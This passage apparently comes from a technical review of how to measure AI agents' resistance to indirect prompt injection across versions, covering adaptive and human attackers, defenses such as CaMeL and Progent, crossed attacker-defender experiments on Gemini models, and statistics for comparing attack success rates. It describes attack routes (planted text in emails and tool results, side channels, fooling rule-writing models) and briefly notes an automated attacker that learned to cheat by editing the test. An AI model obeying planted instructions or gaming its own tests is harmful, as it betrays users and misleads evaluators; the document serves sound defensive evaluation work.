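Adapting doesn't always help the attacker. Google also tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three attackers. In eight of the 24 combinations, the attack developed against the defended model did worse than one developed against the undefended model. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses make the attacker's feedback too noisy to show which attempts are improving, even though the defense remains vulnerable. Testers should therefore try both adaptive attacks and attacks transferred from the undefended model on each version.

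### A public competition and its ranking

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, used human attackers on a much larger scale. Over three weeks, its 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (about 3%). Across the 13 models, the ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organizers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with ordinary tools, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Four belonged to a trial round, which the organizers left out of the results. In each scenario, the participant saw the conversation so far and the target harmful action, then filled in one gap in an email, file or web page. The participant could watch the agent respond and try again before asking for a verdict. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took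 the harmful action, and an AI judge checked for concealment. The organizers gave the models random names so that participants would not favor or avoid a particular company.

These rates are an imperfect ranking of the models' vulnerability, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and how long to persist. If a skilled participant submits 50 variations of a trick that works on one model while beginners attack another, the first model will have a much higher ASR even if the two are equally vulnerable. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so small variations still counted. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in a family that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

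Nasr and colleagues' own competition shows that such rates can mislead. In their Spotlighting challenge, the success rate per submission was higher with the defense than without it for four of six models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Differences in who attacked and how hard they tried may explain much of these increases.

Dziemian and colleagues defend their ranking by noting that most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, that this number had no clear relationship with the ASR, and that the order stayed largely stable as successes accumulated. But a similar number of participants doesn't guarantee similar skill or effort. Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model gives better evidence, because participants no longer choose which attacks each model faces. Claude Opus 4.5 still did best, with an ASR of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had ranked worst, had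 an ASR of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The rerun still favored Opus somewhat, because only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against it.

The models also faced different conditions. Most ran with extended thinking off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. Three models could not process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini had an ASR of 16.2%. The Arena gives good evidence that Opus 4.5 was much harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weaker evidence about how models with similar rates rank.

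### Defenses that restrict actions by design

Nasr and colleagues left out plan-then-execute defenses such as CaMeL. In most of their scenarios, planted text could not have changed the agent's plan, so an attack success rate of zero would not have measured the attacker's skill. A useful test needs scenarios in which outside text legitimately affects what the agent does next, such as a request to read an email and accept any meeting it proposes.

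The attacker's options also change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) suggests several. The attacker can try to make untrusted data look trusted, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, do harm using only permitted actions, or leak information through a side channel, such as whether the program stops with an error.

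Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules before it runs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as already authorized. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Condition | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
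|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack's low success rate does not show that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers designed the attack with Progent in mind, but they used a single handwritten template and did not revise it in a loop after each failure. They say the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They work for a security company that builds products on this kind of defense, so their caution makes them more credible.

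*AutoDojo* (2026) compares several adaptive attacks with equal budgets. Its own attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% of the time against Progent. The best earlier attack succeeded 23.1% and 5.1% of the time, respectively. Progent therefore blocked most attempts by an attack that broke an undefended agent about half the time, which is better evidence that the defense works than Narisetty and colleagues' 2.6%.

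CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections within their threat model, and the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% when undefended. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and which data those actions may use. It does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary that the user then acts on. It also depends on correct labels, which will be wrong if someone tricks the user into pasting the attacker's text into the request. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels. If such a system has to ask the user to approve risky actions, the user may tire of the questions and approve everything. Testers comparing versions of such a defense should therefore check whether the guarantee covers more or less than before, and measure the ASR for attacks it doesn't cover.

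A guarantee can also look stronger than it is because of how testers count successful attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked chatbots directly to extract secrets from their standing instructions. A filter that blocked any response containing text from those instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the judge also looked for the exact text of the secrets and instructions, so the filter blocked nearly everything the judge could have counted as a leak. Both could have missed a secret that the model spelled out in an altered form.

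### Whether adaptive tests exaggerate the risk

Real attackers seldom have all these advantages. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn how an agent responded to it, and a developer who notices hundreds of similar attempts can block them. Google assumed no rate limits or monitoring in its study and tested Gemini without the extra safeguards in the public product. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that Arena participants knew more than a typical attacker, and treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The ASR measured against an adaptive attacker is therefore a poor estimate of how often real users are successfully attacked.

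But attackers can practice in private by subscribing to the same product and refining the text in their own inbox. If they send the victim only the finished version, monitoring the victim's account would reveal a single attempt. Google's tests similarly used programs to refine attacks on invented conversations, then measured the attacks' success on new ones. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop, and an attacker could reuse it against many users.

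Attacks developed on some applications do not always work on others. Hofer and colleagues developed attacks on GPT-5 using tasks from three kinds of application. The attacks still worked on new combinations of tasks in those applications, but none succeeded in a travel-booking application that had not been used to develop them. An attacker who knows little about how the victim uses the agent may therefore do much worse than an adaptive test suggests.

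Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all. They don't consider a defense secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. That standard is reasonable for a developer who claims to have stopped prompt injection, but it is too strict for comparing versions, since a version that takes 10,000 attempts to break is an improvement on one that takes ten. Testers should therefore report the ASR at several budgets, both with and without feedback from the defended agent.

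### Checking that the attacker was strong enough

An adaptive attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the attacker is not. Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment of this kind can prove a defense robust. A failed attack is little evidence of robustness unless the attacker could have broken a weak defense.

Testers can check whether an attacker is strong enough by running the same attacker on a deliberately weak defense, such as an undefended agent or a filter with a known hole. Nasr and colleagues' search broke every scenario on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so PIGuard probably caused the search's lower success rate against it. The search broke only 75% of scenarios on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so its failures on that model are harder to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues never ran their adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have helped show whether the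 attack was weak. In one of their three applications, the standard attack failed every time even without Progent, so those scenarios couldn't show whether Progent helped.

Testers should also plot the ASR against the attack budget and keep attacking until the curve flattens. If the ASR is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure depends more on the size of the budget than on the strength of the defense. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 attempts.

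A flat curve can still mislead. In Deep and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had ten attempts per round and typically made almost no progress for a long time before suddenly extracting the secrets. This happened between rounds 39 and 277, depending on the defense. A tester who stopped at round 200 would have passed two defenses that failed within the next 80 rounds.

Restarting an attack from scratch can reveal successes that a longer single run would miss. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP from scratch four times on each of 80 scenarios. Against GPT-5, one form of the attack had an average attack success rate of 4.7%, but at least one of the four runs succeeded in 30% of scenarios.

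Their study also shows why testers need more than one attack method. On the small model Qwen3-4B, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2%, while gradient-based search reached only 24.1% even though it had access to the model's weights. Replacing tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradients, so access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage. A developer who tested only with a gradient-based method such as GCG might credit the defense for a low ASR that was due to a weak attack.

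The language model that writes the attacks matters just as much. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 Mini as the attacker, the ASR of reusable attacks on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Some attacker models also refuse to write attacks. GPT-5 Mini's final output was empty or a refusal in about 47% of unsuccessful searches, and in about 23% after the researchers changed its instructions. The AI judge guiding the search on Qwen3-4B also gave poor feedback, and was right only 52.3% of the time when it predicted success. A tester who gets a low ASR should check for refusals and bad feedback before crediting the defense.

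Several attack programs can all miss the same technique. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that a test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a whole technique, however well the attacker adapts within the techniques it uses. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker trained by self-play, therefore aims for varied attacks even on the same goal. It also limits the attacker to the access a real one would have, since an automated attacker may learn to cheat by editing parts of the test it shouldn't control. Nasr and colleagues saw a related problem when their attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, and they checked every reported attack by hand.

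An attacker strong enough to test last year's version may be too weak for this year's. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, found that a more capable attacker broke models that had looked robust in public tests. Testers should repeat these checks for every version and include skilled people among the attackers, since people succeeded in every scenario where Nasr and colleagues' search failed.

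## Separating a better defense from a weaker attacker

Suppose a developer tests last year's agent with last year's attack program, and this year's agent with this year's program. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls, the new defense may be better or the new attacker may be weaker. If the ASR stays the same, both may have improved. Testers can distinguish these cases with a crossed design, in which they run both defense versions against both attackers, using the same scenarios and attack budget. Chance aside, a difference between the two versions against one attacker comes from the defense, and a difference between the two attackers on one version comes from the attacker.

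Biologists use the same design to study bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. In *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, Koskella and Parr (2015) froze leaves from eight trees in each of four months, then exposed the September bacteria to phages from every month. The bacteria resisted the older phages better than they resisted September's. Because the older phages might have been scarcer, the researchers also tested July's phages on July's bacteria, which resisted them less than September's bacteria did. If they had only paired bacteria and phages from the same month, they might have seen little change, because each side's gains tend to cancel the other's.

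Bacteria can also lose resistance. In an earlier study of the same trees, phages did best against bacteria from the recent past and worse against bacteria from four months earlier. A new version of a defense could similarly become vulnerable again to an old kind of attack, so testers should run old attackers against it, even ones that look obsolete.

### Why developers need to keep old versions

The old defense against the new attacker is the hardest of the four results to get. Stored results from last year don't help, because an adaptive attacker has to query a running copy of the old version. That requires keeping the old model, filters, standing instructions, tool software and settings. For a commercial product, only the developer can do this, since outsiders lose access when the developer retires a model. The developer can stop selling the old version as long as it still runs inside the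 company.

Kurakin and colleagues say that almost nobody can rerun published adaptive attackers on new frontier models, because most research teams withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse. The one open-source attacker they could use succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their own attacker succeeded in 6, with a budget of 25 queries per scenario.

OpenAI has published results for part of a crossed design. *GPT-Red* reports that the company ran its trained attacker against each model from GPT-5.3 onward, and that the ASR fell steadily to below 4% for GPT-5.6. Using the same attacker throughout is much better than using a different one for each model. But OpenAI had trained this attacker against models up to GPT-5.5, and then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it produced. Both choices favor the newest model, so the drop at GPT-5.6 needs confirming with an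 attacker that had no part in the training.

### Four Gemini models as attackers and defenders

The fullest published example comes from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, they reported running four Gemini models against one another, with each model as both attacker and defender. They also tested three open-weight models as defenders. They turned off the safety filters around the Gemini models, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

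The researchers generated 100 scenarios from a collection of 249 made-up tools in 53 fields, such as banking, recipes and tutoring. In each scenario, the user's task needs tools from one field, and the attacker wants the agent to make a single call to a tool from another. For example, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and heart rate readings. The attacker can insert text into the last tool result the agent reads.

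These goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger because it recognizes the harm, even if it would otherwise have obeyed the planted text. A harmless goal tests only whether the model takes instructions from the wrong source. This helps when comparing versions, because a new model can't score better just by knowing more about security. But the results are a poor guide to how often an attacker could get a payment sent.

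The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents, all running the same model, in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy from a shared collection. The agents propose texts, see how the defender responds, post notes for their teammates and look up the best attempts so far. An attempt earns 0.4 points if the defender calls the right tool and up to 0.6 more if it fills in the right details. An attempt succeeds only if it scores above 0.99, which requires every number to be exact and any text to match almost perfectly. The agents can use partial scores to choose which attempts to improve. Each agent gets 20 queries, or 320 per scenario in total, but only the first 150 count toward the main results.

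The next table gives the percentage of scenarios that each defender resisted within 150 queries, which is 100% minus ASR@150.

| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

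The table offers three natural measures of progress. Against the weakest attacker, 3.6 Flash, the four defenders resisted 17%, 79%, 76% and 100% of scenarios. Against the strongest, 4 Argon, they resisted 3%, 31%, 34% and 87%. When each defender faced an attacker from its own generation, the rates were 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%.

Whichever attacker was used, 3.7 Flash was far more resistant than 3.6 Flash, and 4 Argon was the most resistant model. The size of the last improvement, from 3.8 Flash to 4 Argon, varied with the attacker. It was 24 points against the weakest attacker, 53 against the strongest and 14 with attackers of the same generation.

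Each reading also suggests something that the others contradict. The strongest attacker broke 13% of scenarios on 4 Argon within 150 queries and 34% within 320, but results from the weakest attacker alone would suggest that Google had solved the problem. 3.8 Flash did slightly better than 3.7 Flash against the strongest attacker, but the same-generation series makes it look worse, with a drop from 82% to 73%. From 3.7 Flash to 4 Argon, that series shows a gain of only 5 points, compared with 56 against the strongest attacker. A developer that upgrades the attacker with every release and publishes only the latest result will therefore understate its progress. If it never upgrades the attacker, it will eventually report a perfect score.

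Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. Another table in the paper gives 17% instead of 11% for the same pairing, with 3.8 Flash as attacker and 3.6 Flash as defender.

### What the attacker remembers

An attacker that learns during a test can make the comparison unreliable. Kurakin and colleagues normally froze the attacker's collection of strategies, which they had built beforehand by attacking an older Gemini model. They also tried starting with an empty collection and adding to it after every success. 3.8 Flash resisted 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios when the prepared collection was frozen and 35% when the collection was kept empty, but only 5% when it started empty and grew during the test.

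If an attacker that learns is tested against the old and new versions in sequence, it will be better prepared for whichever version it faces second. *ACEA* (2026), a platform for matching attack programs with defenses, reports an experiment that avoided this by wiping the attacker's memory before each pairing and letting it learn only within that pairing's 30 rounds. Testers can study a learning attacker in the same way, provided it starts from the same state against every version.

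The attacker also has to see the same kinds of information about the defender in each test. When the 3.8 Flash attacker could read 4 Argon's private reasoning, 4 Argon resisted 92% of scenarios instead of 100%.

### Scoring defenses and attackers on one scale

A table with many versions and attackers is hard to take in, and a simple model can summarize it. Give each defense a resistance score *R* and each attacker a strength score *A*. The probability that the defense resists is then:

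P(resist) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R − A))

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Each extra point of resistance multiplies the odds of resisting by about 2.7. Statisticians call this the Rasch model when it compares people with test questions and the Bradley-Terry model when it compares competitors with each other. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units. Biologists use similar models to analyze crossed experiments. For example, *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* fits one to infections of bacteria by phages from past, present and future time points.

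Setting the strength of the 3.6 Flash attacker to zero and fitting the model to the 16 Gemini results gives these scores:

| Model | Resistance as defender | Strength as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The eight scores reproduce all 16 percentages to within about four points. They also explain why the same-generation series looked so flat at the end. From 3.8 Flash to 4 Argon, resistance rose by 3.1 points and attacking strength by about 1.8, so the stronger attacker offset more than half of the defense's improvement in that series.

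4 Argon's score as a defender is the least certain because 4 Argon resisted every attack by three of the four attackers. A perfect result sets a lower limit on resistance but no upper one, so the estimate depends heavily on the 87% result against the fourth attacker. Settling the score would require tests with a stronger attacker.

Testers can extend the model with a third score for how hard each scenario is to attack. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on security tasks, fits a model with one score per agent and one per task, and estimates the uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data 300 times. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the fitted scores ranked the agents in the same order as their plain averages. Fitting a model is more useful when some pairings are missing, for example because nobody kept an old version.

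Using general ability in place of these scores would save a lot of work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach for jailbreaking with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The paper converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). The difference between the attacker's and target's log-odds predicted the attack success rate well for most targets. On the paper's median curve, an attacker that matches its target on MMLU-Pro succeeds within 25 attempts on about 31% of harmful requests. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their MMLU-Pro scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

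Kurakin and colleagues' results are another reason to measure attack and defense separately. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 was about as good as 3.8 Flash at attacking 3.6 Flash, but it resisted 3.8 Flash's attacks in 7% of scenarios, compared with 73% for 3.8 Flash.

### When one scale is not enough

The model assumes that a better defense improves by the same amount, measured in log-odds, against every attacker. That was roughly true from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, where the gain was between 2.7 and 3.4 against each of the four attackers. But these attackers were similar, since all were Gemini models running the same search.

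Giving each attacker a single strength score fails when attackers have different specialties. In Shi and colleagues' email tests, described earlier, Beam Search did better than Actor-Critic against Gemini 2.0 but far worse against Gemini 2.5, a reversal that such scores can't reproduce. The change from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 cut the odds of success by a factor of about 68 for Beam Search and about 3 for Actor-Critic, so an average of the two would not describe either attack.

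Ratings fail in the same way in games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) looked at three Go programs. The first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat the third every time, and the third beat the first in 60%. Ordinary ratings wrongly predicted that the second would usually beat the first. The researchers added numbers to each program's rating to capture such cycles, and the new ratings picked the likely winner in all three pairings.

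An attacker's training affects how specialized it becomes. OpenAI found that attackers trained alongside an improving defender got better against nearly all of its earlier and later versions. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it had practiced on and did worse against others. In another experiment, an attacker trained against nine models learned attacks tailored to each, and these often failed on the other eight. These results support the concern in the *Beam Model Technical Report* about comparing models with an attacker trained against Claude.

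Before relying on one score, testers should compare the fitted percentages with the measured ones for each pairing of attacker and defense. If the fit is far off for one family of attackers, that family needs its own score.

The choice of attackers also biases any average. Three of the four Gemini attackers are nearly equal in strength, and adding ten more like them would pull every defender's average toward its result against weak attackers. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which uses game theory to weight the attackers so that duplicates split the weight one of them would get. A simpler option is to report each defender's worst result against any attacker, which duplicates hardly change. This is usually more relevant to security, since a real attacker can choose the method that works best.

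### Comparing versions scenario by scenario

A crossed design rules out the attacker as the explanation for a difference between two versions, but the difference can still be due to chance. The most efficient check compares the versions on each scenario, because scenarios that are easy to attack on one version are often easy on the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra testing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that, in the median case, a paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

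McNemar's test is the standard method for comparing two versions on the same scenarios when each attack either succeeds or fails. It uses only the scenarios where one version resisted the attack and the other didn't. It checks whether those scenarios split more unevenly between the two versions than coin tosses usually would.

Kurakin and colleagues did not publish results for each scenario, but the totals are enough to test whether 3.8 Flash differed from 3.7 Flash. The largest gap against a single attacker was 82% to 77%. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if 3.8 Flash lost five scenarios that 3.7 Flash had held and gained none. Even then, if the models were equally robust, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time, like five coin tosses, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. If 3.8 Flash lost more than five and gained some back, the evidence would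 be weaker. So there is no clear difference between these two models against any of the four attackers. By the same test, the 53-point gain from 3.8 Flash to 4 Argon is far too large to be luck.

McNemar's exact test can reach the 5% threshold only if at least six scenarios differ, and if only six differ, all must do so in the same direction. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authority, has 45 paired scenarios, so a difference of less than 13 percentage points cannot be significant on a test of that size. The number of scenarios that differ matters as well as the net change, as *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains for clinical trials. A net loss of 6 scenarios is fairly good evidence of a decline if none were gained, but not if 26 were lost and 20 gained.

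Testing many pairings also produces false alarms. Four defenses form six pairs, and with four attackers that makes 24 comparisons. Even if the defenses were all equally good, about one comparison would pass the 5% significance threshold on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in a published ranking of nine models were not significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions. A developer can avoid most of the added strictness by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new version against the previous one under the strongest attacker.

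### Attempts at one scenario are not independent

Testers who make many attempts per scenario should not treat each attempt as independent evidence, because an attacker who has found a weakness in one scenario will often succeed there again. The dependence is even stronger in an adaptive attack, where each attempt builds on the previous ones.

The toy test from the first section had 10 scenarios with 20 attempts each, and all 10 successes fell in one scenario. Treating the 200 attempts as independent gives an ASR of 5% with a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the result depends entirely on whether that one vulnerable scenario is in the test. The standard error calculated from the ten scenario averages is 5 points. Miller found a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions, where the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one.

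Resampling by scenario handles this without a special formula. For each scenario, the tester subtracts the old version's ASR from the new one's. A program then draws scenarios at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, and averages their differences. It always keeps a scenario's attempts together. It repeats this process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is a confidence interval for the change. In the toy test, about a third of these samples would miss the vulnerable scenario and have an ASR of zero, while others would include it two or three times.

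Scenarios may be related too. If several share a user task or a planted location, the program should draw them as a group. If the attacker carries lessons from one scenario to the next, as in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with a growing collection, the order of the scenarios affects the result. Testers then have to repeat the entire attack several times, in different orders, to see how much the ASR varies.

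### How many scenarios a comparison needs

Testers can work out before a test whether it is large enough. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and the two versions' results are unrelated, the number of independent scenarios needed per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

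The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 scenarios. The lower the ASR, the more scenarios it takes to detect a halving.

| True fall in the rate | Scenarios per version, results unrelated | Scenarios if the new version fails only where the old one did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 70 |
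| 10% to 5% | 430 | 150 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 780 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,560 |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 9,400 | 3,130 |

The last column is the best case for a paired test, in which the new version repairs some of the old weaknesses and adds none. Most real comparisons will fall between the two columns. Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios were enough to detect the large differences between Gemini generations, but an unpaired test on them could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more when the rates are near 50%. Neither those 100 scenarios nor the 41 in Gray Swan's competition (37 without the trial round) would be enough to show that a defense's rate had fallen from 2% to 1%.

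Repeating attempts improves precision only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. More answers reduce the randomness within each question but not the randomness from choosing the questions. Suppose a prompt injection test has 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and attempts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.05. The 8,000 attempts then estimate one version's ASR about as precisely as 730 independent attempts would. Even unlimited attempts on those 40 scenarios would give no more precision than 800 independent ones.

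A developer who only wants to know whether a repair worked on those 40 scenarios can treat them as fixed. Uncertainty then comes only from the attempts, and with enough attempts the developer can detect even a tiny improvement. The numbers in the table apply when the developer claims that the new version is safer on tasks outside the test.

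## Predicting success over many attempts from a small test

An attacker can automate thousands of attempts, but few testers can run that many on every scenario. Most would rather run about 100 and predict the success rate at 1,000.

### Where the independence formula goes wrong

The formula given earlier for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, predicts success within *k* attempts from the rate *p* for one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the values as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% at 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% at 100, which is 36 percentage points too high.

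The formula is correct for any one scenario, but applying it to an average wrongly treats every scenario as equally hard. Suppose attacks succeed 45% of the time in 10 scenarios out of 100 and 0.2% of the time in the other 90. The average is again 4.7%. Ten attempts are nearly always enough to break the 10 weak scenarios, and further gains can come only from the other 90, which break very slowly. ASR@100 is 26%, while the formula gives 99%. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average overestimates the success rate for every *k* above one.

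Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4.5 show larger errors. The browser and coding results below are for the model with extended thinking off and no extra safeguards.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR, one attempt | Attempts (k) | ASR@k from the formula | Measured ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch chart | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Launch chart | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Browser | 5.06% | 10 | 41% | 16.2% |
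| Coding | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |

The launch chart and the browser test have almost the same success rate for one attempt, but at ten attempts one rate is twice the other. No formula based only on the single-attempt rate could accurately predict both ten-attempt rates.

### What the Opus 4.5 figures measure

Press accounts disagree about the source of the launch figures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes them to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

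Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts only for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. It reports the Shade coding results at 1 and 200 attempts, and those rates are much lower. The Gray Swan benchmark's attacks came from a public competition, and Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models. The 100 attempts therefore come from a fixed pool, and the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next.

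The system card gives two sets of results for this benchmark, one for indirect prompt injection only and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The 63.0% probably belongs to the second set. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on indirect injection alone. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors by then, but the corrections are unlikely to explain the 46-point gap. The well-known figures still show how success grows with the number of attempts, as long as readers don't take them as the risk from a malicious email.

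### Why the average follows a power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this growth using data from repeated jailbreaking attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the independence formula held, so the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially. For most models, the average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining gap to 100% by the same factor.

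The hardest requests cause the difference. The attacker succeeds on easy requests early, so the later pace depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. The paper proves that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which is consistent with the theory. The attacker succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average, and the success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

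A tester can therefore predict ASR@k by estimating how success probabilities are spread across scenarios, instead of extending the curve by eye. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known exponent and found that it cut the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. But their method sorts scenarios into bins to fit the spread, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this biases the estimates downward.

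### The SABER method

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the bins with a method called SABER, described in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each scenario has a fixed success probability θ and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This distribution can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). The average success rate for one attempt is α ÷ (α + β).

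A scenario survives *k* independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^k. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of scenarios still unbroken:

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) ÷ Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As *k* grows, the second bracket approaches k^−α. The first bracket doesn't depend on *k*, so it can be written as a constant *C*:

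ASR@k ≈ 1 − C × k^−α

The exponent α therefore sets the pace. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts leave only a tenth of the unbroken scenarios standing. If α is 0.25, they leave 56%. (Feng and colleagues describe this the wrong way round in one passage, where they write that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formulas and results agree with the version here.)

To estimate α and β, the tester makes *n* attempts at each scenario and counts the successes, *s*. Under the model, the probability of a given count is:

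P(s) = (n choose s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) ÷ B(α, β)

This is the Beta-binomial distribution, where B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b) ÷ Γ(a + b). A computer finds the α and β that make all the observed counts most likely. The model's advantage over s ÷ n is in scenarios with no successes, where s ÷ n gives 0. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success probability of 0.001% or 0.5%, and the model allows for both based on the results from the other scenarios.

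The last step removes the constant *C*. The tester has already measured ASR@n, so the formula only has to carry the unbroken share forward from there to a larger number of attempts, *N*:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. It usually did better than putting α and β directly into the power law, partly because it starts from a measured result even when the Beta distribution is only roughly right.

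They tested it on 159 harmful requests with three jailbreaking methods, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. To get the true answers, they made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination. They then used 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, to predict ASR@1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 points on average. A baseline that used s ÷ n as each request's exact probability of success was off by 12.04 points, largely because it gave a probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts.

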